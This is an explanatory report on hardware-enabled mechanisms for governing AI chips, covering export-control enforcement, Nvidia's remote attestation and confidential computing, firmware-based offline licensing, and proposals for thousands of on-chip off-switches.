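# Hardware-enabled mechanisms for governing AI chips

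## What are hardware-enabled mechanisms, and what are they meant to achieve?

Hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs) are features of an AI chip, or of the hardware immediately around it, that help someone verify or enforce a rule about the chip's use. One such feature might let a regulator confirm remotely that a chip is not in China. Another might stop the chip from working once its licence runs out. Researchers have proposed most of these mechanisms since 2023, first to enforce export controls and then, more ambitiously, to check whether countries are keeping an agreement on AI. Most of the mechanisms are still only proposals, though some of the necessary parts already exist in chips on sale today.

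### Chips, clusters and firmware

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the large matrix calculations used in AI. The usual example is a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit) such as the H100 from Nvidia, the leading designer. A server is a computer in a data-centre rack that holds several of these chips, often eight. A cluster is a large number of servers joined by fast links, called the interconnect, so that they can work on a single job. Firmware is low-level software stored on a device that starts the device and controls its basic functions. A manufacturer can update firmware after the sale, but nobody can change the circuits in the silicon.

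Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, using large amounts of data. Developers measure this work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. A 2023 US executive order, no longer in force, required developers to report any model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. An H100 chip performs roughly 10^15 FLOP per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training, so a run of that size would take one chip about 3,000 years. It would take a hundred thousand chips about twelve days if they never had to wait for one another.

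A frontier model (one at or near the limit of current capability) does not fit in one chip's memory, so developers split the model and its data across many chips, which must exchange results at every step. That is why O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, treat the fast links between chips as a place where outsiders could check or limit training. They estimate that a typical frontier cluster has more than 100,000 H100 chips.

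### Hashes, keys, signatures and nonces

Almost every proposal borrows a few standard tools from cryptography.

A hash is a short, fixed-length fingerprint of a piece of data. A hash function computes it from an input of any length, and even a slight change to the input gives an unrelated result. Under SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and that of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with a given hash, so a chip that holds the hash of its approved firmware can detect even a one-letter change.

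A public key and a private key are a matched pair of numbers. The owner publishes the public key and keeps the private key secret, and nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one. A chip maker could lock its private key in a vault and permanently fix the public key into every chip it sells. A thief who took a chip apart and read the public key would gain nothing, because that key can only be used for checking.

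The thief cannot produce a digital signature, a number that only the holder of the private key can compute for a given message but that anyone with the public key can check. As a toy example, suppose the public key is the pair (33, 3) and the private key is 7. To sign a message whose hash is 4, the signer raises 4 to the 7th power, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16. Anyone can check the signature by raising 16 to the 3rd power, dividing by 33 and confirming that the remainder, 4, matches the hash. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the private key, so real keys of this type use numbers hundreds of digits long that nobody knows how to factor. Chip designers often prefer a scheme named ECDSA, which uses different mathematics and needs smaller keys, but the private key still signs and the public key still checks.

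A nonce is a number used once to guard against replayed messages. Suppose a regulator checks whether a chip still runs approved firmware, and the chip returns a signed confirmation. The owner could record that response, tamper with the firmware, and replay the recording at the next check. To prevent this, the regulator sends a new random number with every request, and the chip has to sign its response together with that number. A recorded response contains an old number, so it fails the check.

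### The problem after the sale

A government that controls exports can examine a sale before it happens but can see little of what happens afterwards. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, reports that exporters and officials at the US Department of Commerce had no reliable way to learn who held an exported AI chip or how the holder was using it. The paper cites a smuggler who set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 chips from a reseller, and installed them in a local data centre to fool inspectors before shipping them to China. Investigators can take years to expose a shell company, which costs a few thousand dollars and takes days at most to create.

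Nobody has a full inventory of AI chips either. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware, could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. Epoch AI could match only 15% of the chips to a particular facility, but it looked only for large sites, and a determined government would find more.

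How AI chips are used is harder to observe than who owns them. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations, but regulators depend on the developers' own figures. Ansari (2026) found in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical means of checking such figures.

When officials cannot tell harmless customers from dangerous ones after chips are delivered, they tend to restrict whole countries, including their honest buyers. CNAS argues that this pushes foreign firms to design American suppliers out of their products.

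Hardware-enabled mechanisms are built into chips because chips are physical objects that very few companies can make, whereas data and algorithms can be copied freely. O'Gara and colleagues point to Nvidia in design, TSMC in fabrication and ASML in manufacturing equipment. They cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule aimed at those chips would leave almost all other electronics unaffected.

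Besides helping to catch smugglers, hardware-enabled mechanisms might allow looser export controls. If chips could show that they remain in Vietnam, the US government would have less reason to ban sales to Vietnam. The mechanisms might also support agreements on AI. Rivals who suspect each other of secretly breaking an agreement have a reason to break it first, and trustworthy reports from chips might reduce that suspicion. Companies could use hardware to enforce their terms of service, such as Nvidia's ban on certain uses of its cheaper gaming chips. Looser export controls are the largest of these hoped-for benefits, but O'Gara and colleagues say that governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing them, and would probably want other layers of defence anyway.

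### From 2023 to 2026

Hardware-enabled mechanisms would build on technology already in common use. CNAS gives the examples of iPhone hardware that blocks unauthorised applications and Google's remote checks that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres. CNAS also lists a 2021 Center for Strategic and International Studies paper on digitising export controls among the earlier discussions of the policy idea.

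Yonadav Shavit applied the idea to AI training in 2023. In Shavit's scheme, as Ansari describes it, firmware on the chip periodically saves a snapshot of the model's weights and computes its hash. Inspectors collect logs from a sample of chips and check them against the developer's account of the training run. In October 2023, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau asked the public for hardware-based ways to limit the training of large models, and suggested that chips with such features might be exempt from some export controls.

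Two reports followed in January 2024. The first, CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, proposed a hardened security module on every high-performance data-centre AI chip. The module would block the chip unless its firmware, software and any required licence were up to date. The report estimated that leading firms could close the security gaps in 18 months to four years. The second, *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, coined the term "hardware-enabled mechanism". Its subtitle refers to the bureau's question about exemptions.

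Later work split between quick, imperfect designs and slower, stronger ones. In April 2024, James Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Minimal Firmware-Based Design* (2024) described offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid signed licence. Petrie estimated that a firmware update could bring this to existing chips within a year, provided they had certain fairly common security features. Three months later, the *flex HEGs memo* (2024) set a much stricter standard. Even highly sophisticated physical tampering should not be able to bypass the check without permanently disabling the device, and authorities should be able to change the rules without new hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues developed this plan, known as flexHEG, in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2024). Its later version centres on a guarantee processor,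 an auxiliary processor beside the AI chip that monitors its traffic. In a fuller 2025 report quoted by Ansari, the designers relaxed their standard slightly, accepting that early versions may have to compromise on security.

By September 2025, proponents of the firmware approach saw weaknesses in it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) warns that a sophisticated physical attack could exploit a single point of failure in a firmware-based switch, and proposes thousands of small security blocks across the chip that each check for authorisation independently. In 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found on-site inspectors in seven, on-chip verification in four and firmware-based offline licensing in three. These proposals mostly treat chip mechanisms as a supplement to human inspectors.

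### The design space

Reports classify these mechanisms differently. RAND's report develops two designs, both of which restrict the chip's owner. Its version of offline licensing would cut a chip to 1% of its computing performance when the licence expired, and its Fixed Set design would let a chip communicate at high speed only with a preauthorised group of other chips. In January 2024, CNAS divided mechanisms by purpose into verification, which lets another party check a user's claim about a computation, and operating licences, which can stop the chip. By December, CNAS was listing specific mechanisms: location verification, bandwidth bottlenecking (another name for Fixed Set), offline licensing, metering of the chip's computation, and features that keep consumer chips distinct from data-centre chips.

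Ansari's taxonomy is the broadest, with 20 mechanisms that monitor the use of computing power, verify a claim about it, or enforce a rule. On the four-point readiness scale, "currently deployable" means that functional prototypes or production systems exist, and "near-term" means that the remaining work is engineering. "Requires R&D" covers plausible ideas without a working prototype, and "speculative" covers concepts with no clear path to construction. The table's third column is based on Ansari's descriptions, because the taxonomy sorts mechanisms only by function. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an area of a processor isolated from the rest of the machine, including the operator's software. Remote attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and loaded software.

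| Mechanism | Function | Where it sits | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud billing and usage records | Monitor | Provider's software | Currently deployable |
| Workload classification | Monitor | Provider's software | Currently deployable in cooperative clouds; near-term against evasion |
| Identity checks on cloud customers | Monitor | Provider's procedures | Near-term |
| Power monitoring | Monitor | Electricity meters, remote sensing | Currently deployable for coarse detection; near-term for singling out AI |
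| On-chip metering | Monitor | Silicon, firmware or board | Requires R&D |
| Location tracking | Monitor | Software or firmware; silicon in stronger versions | Near-term; stronger versions require R&D |
| Chip registry and trade tracking | Monitor | Official records | Near-term; trade-data analysis currently deployable |
| TEE attestation of workloads | Verify | Silicon and firmware | Requires R&D |
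| Proof of training | Verify | Firmware, plus later checks | Requires R&D |
| Guarantee-processor claims | Verify | Board | Requires R&D |
| Remote attestation with licences | Verify | Silicon and firmware | Near-term on commercial TEEs; requires R&D against determined attackers |
| Multi-party approval of training runs | Verify | Not settled | Speculative |
| On-site inspection | Verify | Outside the chip | Currently deployable |
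| Cloud access control | Enforce | Provider's software | Currently deployable |
| Limits on chip-to-chip links | Enforce | Silicon or firmware; external network | Speculative on the chip; near-term for external limits |
| Embedded off-switches | Enforce | Silicon | Requires R&D |
| Remote slowdown or shutdown | Enforce | Silicon or firmware | Requires R&D; politically speculative |
| Export controls | Enforce | Law | Currently deployable |
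| Compute licensing | Enforce | Law; silicon or firmware if automatic | Currently deployable for reporting; requires R&D in hardware |
| Controls on chipmaking equipment and factories | Enforce | Law | Currently deployable for equipment; near-term for full production controls |

Ansari rates some version of nine of the 20 mechanisms as currently deployable. All nine work from outside the chip, and the mechanisms built into the chip are still unfinished. These ratings are one researcher's judgements from published work, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Secret or proprietary projects could be further along.

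CNAS is more optimistic about metering, noting that high-end AI chips already contain much of the necessary hardware. Ansari agrees that the counters exist, but objects that they were built for debugging and are accessible through firmware interfaces. So a counter that is good enough for a cooperative cloud company may be useless against someone who wants to cheat.

### Who the opponent is

In this field the opponent is often the chip's own legal owner, and resources vary enormously. Ansari distinguishes three classes.

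A commercial firm that wants to avoid licensing costs or reporting duties has mostly logical methods as its realistic options, such as altering firmware where the start-up checks are weak, disguising a training run as something else, or exploiting a flaw in the code that validates licences. Ansari thinks existing techniques can handle these methods in principle.

A well-resourced non-state group working from a country that leaves it alone can also carry out selective physical attacks. With commercially available tools, it can extract a secret key by measuring a chip's power draw or electromagnetic emissions, or make a licence check give the wrong result by disturbing the voltage at the right instant.

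State laboratories can open a chip, probe its wiring and edit its circuits with an ion beam. They work on one chip at a time, and Ansari considers this economically implausible for thousands of chips. The bigger danger from a state is a back door inserted during design, fabrication or packaging, which would affect an entire production run.

Ansari concludes that protection does not have to be perfect, but it should make cheating more expensive than compliance for firms and non-state groups. When a state tampers with its own chips, it should leave evidence that inspectors can find, much as nuclear inspectors look for signs of diversion. Such evidence is of little use if a chip is smuggled into a country that admits no inspectors. CNAS classifies settings as minimally, covertly or openly adversarial, and recommends tamper-evident chips where occasional physical inspection is possible.

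## How does a chip prove its identity and the software it runs?

A regulator who receives a message from an AI chip abroad needs to know that a genuine chip sent it and that nobody has altered the firmware that produced it. Cloud customers want similar assurance about the machines they rent, so chip makers have already built remote attestation, mentioned earlier, to provide it. Attestation depends on a secret key inside the chip and on a start-up process in which each piece of software checks the next.

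Nvidia's H100 is the best-documented example among AI chips, although Nvidia publishes few of the details. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026), from IBM Research and Ohio State University, reconstructed much of the process on an H100 server. They modified the open-source parts of Nvidia's driver (the software a computer uses to control its GPU), intercepted messages between the driver and the chip, and compared the results with Nvidia's patents.

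### From the fused key to the running firmware

During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique private key into each GPU's fuses, microscopic links that can't be restored once blown. Only a small security processor inside the chip can read the key. Nvidia then issues a certificate, a signed statement that the matching public key belongs to a genuine Nvidia GPU. Another certificate confirms the key that signed this one, and so on up to a root certificate, which Nvidia signs itself. Checkers accept the root certificate because they already hold a copy. The full chain on an H100 has five certificates.

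The root of trust is the part of the chip that holds the secret key and checks the first code to run. Some boards add an external root of trust, a controller made by the company Microchip, which checks that code again. Nothing inside the chip checks the chip's own root of trust, so its starting code sits in read-only memory, where not even Nvidia can change it. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body, that if a cryptographic method built into hardware becomes obsolete, the owner has to replace the hardware.

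Secure boot extends trust from this starting point to the rest of the firmware. On the H100, the read-only code checks Nvidia's signature on the firmware of a first security processor and starts it. The driver, which runs on the owner's computer, then places the firmware for the GPU's main control processor in ordinary memory, where the owner could alter it. The security processor makes its own copy, checks the copy's signature, and only then allows it to run. The newly started code loads and checks a larger program, which manages the GPU from then on. If the owner has altered a stage, it fails its check and does not run.

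A valid signature shows only that Nvidia approved the firmware at some point. Nvidia signed older versions too, some with security holes it has since fixed. Its recent data-centre chips are protected against loading old versions, but CNAS doubts that this protection would hold against someone with physical access. A remote checker therefore needs to identify exactly which version is running.

The chip measures what it loads. Each measurement is a hash of a piece of firmware or a group of settings, and the H100 has room for 64 of them. Later code cannot overwrite an earlier measurement, because when a new value arrives for an occupied slot, the chip hashes the old and new values together and stores the result. Malicious code that loads late can therefore add to the record but cannot restore the value that an untampered start-up would have produced. Measuring every register and memory cell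 would be impractical, so Nvidia's engineers chose to measure the settings that matter most for security.

The chip signs its reports with an attestation key rather than the fused key. It derives this key pair from the fused secret and measurements of early firmware, so different firmware would yield a different key. The fused key signs a certificate for the attestation key, which ties every report to one physical chip.

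### One attestation exchange, step by step

Suppose a bank rents an H100 from a cloud company and wants to check it before sending customer records. The bank's checking program, called the verifier, follows the steps below. The certificate and measurement checks are those traced by Gu and colleagues, and the nonce is described in Intel's documentation for its own attestation service.

1. The verifier collects the GPU's certificates. It discards the root certificate that came with them and uses its own copy, because a tampered driver could supply a complete false chain with a false root. It checks every signature in the chain and asks an online Nvidia service whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates.
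2. The verifier sends the GPU a new 32-byte nonce.
3. The GPU assembles a report containing its measurements and the nonce, and signs it with the attestation key.
4. The verifier checks the signature, using the public key in the attestation certificate, and confirms that the nonce is the one it sent.
5. The verifier reads the driver and firmware versions from the report and downloads Nvidia's signed lists of the correct hashes for those versions. If a list gives a hash beginning 2cf24dba and the chip has reported one beginning 185f8db3, the check fails.
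6. If everything matches, the bank's software marks the GPU as ready, and the GPU starts accepting programs.

The nonce stops the cloud company from replaying an old report. In Intel's service the nonce also expires, so a client whose request takes too long may have to start again. But a valid report covers only the moment when the chip signed it, and Nvidia says the exchange typically happens once, at start-up. To monitor a chip's condition over a whole year, a regulator would have to request new reports repeatedly, with a new nonce each time.

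Timing the response can also give a chip's rough location. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a signed response arrives 20 milliseconds after the nonce went out, the chip can be at most 3,000 kilometres away, since the signal had to go there and back. Ansari reports an estimate by Brass and Aarne that a software version of this check would need several dozen trusted servers around the world and cost less than $1 million over several years. Slow networks make a chip look farther away than it is, so the method can show that a chip is near a server in Singapore but cannot easily show that it is in China. The key must also stay secret, because anyone who extracted it could answer from a computer next to the server.

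The customer can run the verifier inside its own rented machine or use a remote service, such as Nvidia's or Intel's. Intel's service still depends on Nvidia, because it forwards the GPU's evidence to Nvidia and copies the result into its own signed answer. Intel recommends checking the CPU and GPU together, which is more secure than checking the GPU alone.

### Nvidia's confidential computing

Nvidia built attestation into the H100 as part of confidential computing, a mode that protects data while the chip processes it. The idea grew out of a feature that prevented other parts of the GPU from copying decoded frames of Hollywood films out of protected memory. Nvidia released the H100 version to early users in July 2023.

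The mode works only with a CPU that has its own trusted execution environment. A cloud server usually runs several virtual machines, simulated computers that different customers rent, and the operator's software can normally read the memory of all of them. Certain Intel and AMD processors encrypt a virtual machine's memory with keys that the operator does not have. Nvidia extends this protection to the GPU by reserving most of the GPU's memory as a protected region that the server cannot read and encrypting everything that leaves it. The CPU and GPU exchange encrypted data through a shared area of memory called a bounce buffer.

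The signed report contains the 64 measurement records and a block of data that identifies the driver and firmware versions. It also shows whether the GPU is in a debugging mode, but not how much computation the GPU has done. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) explains that the full confidential mode disables the GPU's performance counters because an operator could use them to infer what a customer was doing. Some proposals for metering would rely on those counters.

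Arithmetic runs at normal speed in this mode because the GPU's cores work on unencrypted data in the GPU's own memory. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) attributes the slowdown mainly to moving data between the CPU and the GPU, and to a delay whenever the CPU starts a new task on the GPU. In the original release, encrypted transfers ran at about 4 gigabytes per second, so filling the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory would have taken 20 seconds instead of just over one. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) similarly summarises early measurements on the H100 generation, which Nvidia calls Hopper. Performance stays close to normal when running a model involves a lot of computation and few transfers, but transfer-heavy work slows down.

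Frontier training involves heavy traffic between GPUs, which Hopper protects only partially. A customer can rent all eight GPUs in a Hopper server as one confidential group, but data travels between them unencrypted over NVLink, Nvidia's fast link between chips. Gu and colleagues attribute the lack of encryption to performance. Routing the traffic through the encrypted CPU connection would be secure but far slower than NVLink, which carries hundreds of gigabytes per second.

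Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts NVLink as well. *The Serialized Bridge*, which tested the B300 version, describes how an operator can divide a server into confidential groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs. Nvidia had documented both of these modes by August 2025, although Ansari's April 2026 survey still treated the lack of multi-GPU support as the central limitation of GPU confidential computing. Scale remains a limitation, since eight chips are a tiny part of a 100,000-chip cluster. Nvidia has begun to extend attestation to the network, and its *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers several of its network cards and its NVLink 6 switch.

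Single-GPU attestation works the same way on both generations, according to Nvidia's *Blackwell Single GPU Attestation Example*. Many chips already sold, including some sold to China, have the hardware a government would need to use it. Nvidia's release notes for the confidential mode list the H20 and H800, which Nvidia made to comply with US export rules, among the supported chips.

### What outside researchers found

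Gu and colleagues tested how well the H100 hides its inner workings from the server's operator. Their program read the GPU's entire 16-megabyte range of control registers, four bytes at a time, in normal mode and then in confidential mode. In normal mode, about 8% of the roughly 4.2 million reads returned data. In confidential mode, 99.78% returned zero, but 1,042 locations gave other values. Nvidia does not publish the function of most registers, so the researchers could not tell whether the exposed ones were dangerous.

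They also examined six routes by which data travels between the protected virtual machine and the GPU. Nvidia encrypts the content of commands to the GPU's control processor but leaves some of the bookkeeping for those commands in memory that the operator can read. The researchers showed that an operator could find the bookkeeping table by searching memory for a page that begins with its own address. The operator could then track which commands were in progress, and might reorder, repeat or drop them by changing unprotected pointers. The route for users' programs and data goes through closed Nvidia software, and the researchers could not determine how secure it was. They reported all their findings to Nvidia.

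These weaknesses matter more to the bank than to a regulator because they involve leaked data and disrupted commands. None of the findings involved a forged attestation report or a stolen key. But the team tested only the H100, one GPU at a time, and their threat model excluded sophisticated physical attacks.

The security firm CENSUS evaluated confidential GPUs in cloud settings and found that the core attestation steps worked as expected. It objected that outsiders cannot independently verify the firmware that all the trust depends on, and that the signing arrangements concentrate trust in the vendors. Nvidia issues the certificates, runs the revocation service and publishes the expected hashes. A valid report therefore shows that a GPU is in a state Nvidia has approved, and anyone who obtained Nvidia's signing keys could approve a different state.

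### AMD, Google and the open designs

AMD, Apple and Intel also sell chips with many of the features that governance would need, according to CNAS. AMD's server CPUs provide one of the two protected environments on which Nvidia's confidential mode can run. However, *Confidential LLM Inference* found in September 2025 that, among AI accelerators, only Nvidia's had a trusted execution environment entering large-scale use. Google has mostly kept its AI chips, called tensor processing units (TPUs), in its own data centres. It runs hardware checks on its machines there, but a foreign government could learn from these checks only if Google shared the evidence and the government had a way to verify it.

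Caliptra and OpenTitan address the objection that outsiders cannot inspect a vendor's root of trust, because their designs are public. Caliptra is a block that chip makers can build into their own processors. It holds a device secret, measures firmware as it loads, and signs the results. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched the project in 2022 through the Open Compute Project. OpenTitan, which Google started in 2019 and the British non-profit lowRISC manages, is a complete security chip that can sit beside a larger processor, as Microchip's controller does on some Nvidia boards. Petrie and colleagues recommend designs of this kind for their guarantee processor, so that the public could examine the logic that checks compliance.

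Open designs make it easier to look for mistakes and hidden functions, but a buyer still has to know that the factory built what the design specifies. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists checking this as an open research problem. A checker would need to scan the layout of a finished chip and compare it with the published description of its circuits. An open design also doesn't determine who signs the certificates and the firmware.

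### What a valid report leaves out

The GPU's measurements cover its firmware, driver and settings. The CPU's part of the report covers the software that the virtual machine loads when it starts. Neither part reveals the purpose of the work. A developer could also include a hash of the training code, but a hash can only show that two pieces of code are the same, so a regulator who has never read the code learns nothing useful from it. Reading the code is hard if its author has tried to disguise it, and Baker and colleagues list verifying workload code "despite any potential obfuscation" as another unsolved problem. Even undisguised code may not reveal the purpose, since the same program could train a model on customer-service chats or on papers about pathogens.

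Baker and colleagues divide verification into checking that declared uses of AI chips comply with the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. Attestation mainly helps with declared uses, because a chip in a hidden data centre receives no nonce and signs nothing. Even when officials know that a chip exists, it may fail to respond because it is broken, in storage or disconnected from the network. To interpret a missing response, officials would need a list of chips and a rule about how often each one must respond.

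### Protecting a customer and informing an outsider

Nvidia designed its system to protect a customer's data from the owner of the machine. A regulator enforcing export controls also distrusts the owner, but the owner is often the customer too. Several features that help a customer such as a bank are therefore not useful to the regulator.

The bank's strongest protection is refusing to send its records if a report fails. The chip's owner decides whether to turn on the confidential mode, using a software tool and a reset. A cloud company that left it off would lose the bank's business, but a smuggler would lose nothing. A regulator would have to choose the nonce and check the signed report itself, because the suspect would control the virtual machine and could invent the result of any verifier running inside it.

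Nertney and Mandakolathur exclude denial of service from the threats that the confidential mode defends against. If the operator cuts the power or the network, a bank using the chip suffers an outage but its secrets stay safe, whereas a regulator loses its evidence. They also exclude sophisticated physical attacks. That is reasonable if the machine belongs to an established cloud company with contracts and a reputation to protect, but much less so if the chip's owner has a laboratory and plenty of time, particularly since researchers have repeatedly found flaws in the Intel and AMD environments that the GPU relies on.

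Rival governments would also have reason to doubt a chip's report, because each would be relying on hardware, certificates and reference hashes from the side it was trying to check. China would have little reason to accept an Nvidia report as proof that American companies were keeping an agreement, and the United States would be equally wary of a report from Huawei. Baker and colleagues count untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for checks built into chips.

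Ansari thinks there is a substantial but narrowing gap between commercial attestation and a version that could resist a state with physical access to the chip. Even with better security, the owner could ignore a request for attestation, so a regulator needs something to withhold, as the bank withholds its records. It could refuse to approve further exports to an owner whose chips don't respond, or it could require a licence without which the chip stops working.

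## How would a chip that needs a renewable licence work?

An authority cannot rely on a remote command to switch off a stolen chip, because the thief can keep the chip offline. Under offline licensing, a chip therefore stops working when its licence runs out, unless the authority issues another. Intel's On Demand programme is similar. As O'Gara and colleagues point out, its customers buy licences that unlock extra functions in Intel processors. But a smuggler would work hard to defeat the licence check, unlike customers who chose to buy the feature.

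### A licence delivered by firmware

*Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) describes the simplest version that a chip maker could deliver as a firmware update. The licence is a small file containing one chip's ID, a licence number, and an amount of use measured in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 cycles, about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second, roughly the speed of an H100. The authority signs the file with its private key. The matching public key is stored in the firmware, where the chip maker's signature protects it from changes.

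The chip then goes through these steps:

1. After secure boot, the chip looks for a licence in its permanent memory.
2. It checks that the licence names this chip, that the licence number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the signature is valid.
3. If no licence passes, the chip reports that it needs one and does no computation.
4. If a licence passes, the chip permanently records its number and adds the allowance to a meter.
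5. The meter counts down as the chip runs. At zero, the chip halts and goes back to looking for a licence.

Each licence includes a chip ID so that an owner cannot unlock thousands of chips with it, and a licence number so that the owner cannot keep loading the same file for ever. A chip that has used licences 1 to 6 will accept number 7 but will never accept number 6 again.

This only works if the owner can't rewrite the record of used licences. Ordinary flash memory isn't good enough, because the owner could copy its contents, use up a licence and then restore the copy. Petrie suggests recording licences in spare fuses, but thinks a chip might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. A chip that had 100 spare bits and burned one for each licence could renew about every 18 days for five years. More frequent renewals would need more fuses, and Petrie could not tell from public documents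 how much fuse space the H100 has left.

Petrie proposes a nonce, a number used only once, for chips without any secure storage. The chip generates a new nonce each time it starts, and the owner has to get the authority to sign it, so the chip needs no record of old licences. But the owner has to reach the authority after every restart, whereas an owner with numbered licences can store several in advance.

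Petrie, who had no access to the chips' internal designs, guessed that a firmware-only proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six. The task should be simpler than building the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because the chip does not have to distinguish between kinds of work. Two years after Petrie's estimate, Ansari knew of no working prototype.

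### Counting use instead of days

A calendar date would be easier for lawyers to write into a licence but harder for a chip to enforce. The chip would need a clock that kept correct time while the machine was unplugged, and O'Gara and colleagues note that an owner might slow such a clock by changing the temperature or interfering with its power supply. The chip could not rely on the server for the date, because the owner controls the server.

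A meter that counts clock cycles only has to work while the chip is running. All AI chips can already count cycles, and Petrie expects most to have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them and discard the remaining allowance if their readings were inconsistent. The cycle count also closely approximates hours of use, which is enough if the aim is just to turn chips on or off.

An unused allowance never expires, so an owner could save up licences and use them two years later, after the authority had stopped approving new ones. Petrie proposes that before the authority issues more licences, it demand an attestation report showing that the chip has used its earlier ones. A tamper-resistant clock would be a stronger remedy, since each licence could then also have an expiry date.

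In Petrie's design, a chip also loses the rest of its current licence whenever it loses power. Keeping the licence would require secure memory that the chip could rewrite often, and a fuse can only be burned once. An owner who restarts a chip two days into a seven-day licence loses the remaining five days. This inconveniences honest owners, but it also affects thieves, as the example below shows.

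Other proposals would limit computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes giving each chip a budget in FLOP, so that a developer could not complete a training run above a certain size without renewed approval. This requires a FLOP count that the owner can't falsify, which is harder than counting cycles.

### When the allowance runs out

Petrie's chip stops completely when its licence expires, whereas the RAND design cuts the chip to 1% of its performance. Under the RAND design, 10,000 stolen chips would be equivalent to 100, far too few for frontier training, but an honest owner whose renewal was late could still test the machines and retrieve saved work. O'Gara and colleagues mention an intermediate option that slows only one function, such as memory transfers.

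An authority can create a grace period without adding anything to the chip. Petrie would like chips to store several licences, so that the next one takes over when the current one is used up. An owner who always holds a spare seven-day licence has seven days to sort out a missed renewal.

It also matters whether a chip can recover from a failed check. *5G CATS* (2026) describes an anti-smuggling design in which a chip must keep answering radio challenges within a time limit. Any limit strict enough to be useful will sometimes reject a legitimate chip. At the rate assumed in *5G CATS*, one failure in 1,000 checks, a legitimate chip checked every hour would fail about nine times a year. Under the predecessor design, PowerCATS, the first failure would have permanently disabled the chip by overwriting a key it needed to start.

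The newer design replaces this penalty with a signed lease that the chip receives after each successful check. The chip halts when the lease expires and resumes after the next successful check. Blocking the radio signal also halts it. A cheater whose chip fails only some checks could still compute between failures, so the authority flags any chip that fails nine or more of 1,000 checks. A compliant chip has about a one-in-a-million chance of failing that many through bad luck, provided its failures are independent.

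### Thousands of off-switches on one chip

Anyone who could stop the firmware from comparing the meter with the allowance, or disable the step that halts the chip, could run the chip indefinitely. Petrie's *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* proposes moving the licence check from firmware into the silicon and repeating it thousands of times.

The chip contains copies of a security block, each of which controls a small but essential part of the chip's work. A block might perform additions or switch packets of data left or right. Each block generates a 128-bit nonce from electronic noise. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks, the owner passes them to the authority, and the authority returns a licence for each block. The block verifies its licence with a public key wired permanently into its circuits and adds the number of operations the licence allows to its own counter. The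 counter starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls with every operation. When it reaches zero again, the block stops doing its part of the work.

The blocks would take up little space. Petrie bases this estimate on a published circuit that checks ECDSA signatures with about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors. Ten thousand blocks would need about 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. They would take up the same share of the chip's area only if they were packed as densely as the rest of the chip.

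Redundancy forces an attacker to defeat most of the blocks, whereas in computer security one gap is usually enough. Errors from even a few blocks would spoil the calculation, and the attacker also has to avoid damaging the logic next to them. If a carefully timed voltage disturbance fooled each block 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 100 of the 10,000 blocks would still work as intended. An attacker with an ion beam would need thousands of precise edits on every chip, and the main opponent Petrie imagines, a secret billion-dollar project, wants to unlock more than 10,000 chips.

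But redundancy doesn't protect against a flaw that all the blocks share. A mistake in their design, a break in the signature scheme or a stolen signing key would let an attacker unlock all 10,000 at once. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several designs on the same chip. One variant replaces random numbers with a counter in antifuses, which are bits that the chip can write only once. Daily licences for five years would use about 2,000 of them.

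Another variant uses no cryptography. Each block shares 10,000 secret bits with the authority, its nonce selects 50 of them, and a valid licence must supply those 50. Every licence therefore reveals some of the secret. After about 100 licences, an eavesdropper might know half the bits and would have to guess around 25 of the 50 in each new request. Trying all of the roughly 34 million possibilities would take about a year if the block allows one attempt per second.

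An attacker could also leave the blocks alone and write a program that uses only unguarded parts of the chip. Petrie proposes auditing the layout to make sure that every route for computation or data passes through several blocks. *WADJET* (2026) shows the principle on a small scale, using a chip with reconfigurable circuits. A gate holding an authority's key sits between the processor and a small accelerator, and the processor has no other route to the accelerator's controls. *WADJET* authorises jobs and does not issue renewable licences, and its prototype depends on the program that loads the key being trustworthy. An H100 would also have far more routes to check.

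Petrie names several drawbacks. Although the blocks are small, fitting thousands of them among the other circuits could complicate the chip's physical design. A flaw in the blocks could stop a lawful owner's chip from working, though Petrie thinks designers could manage this risk as they do for the many other ready-made components in a chip. New chips also take years to design and even longer to replace the old ones.

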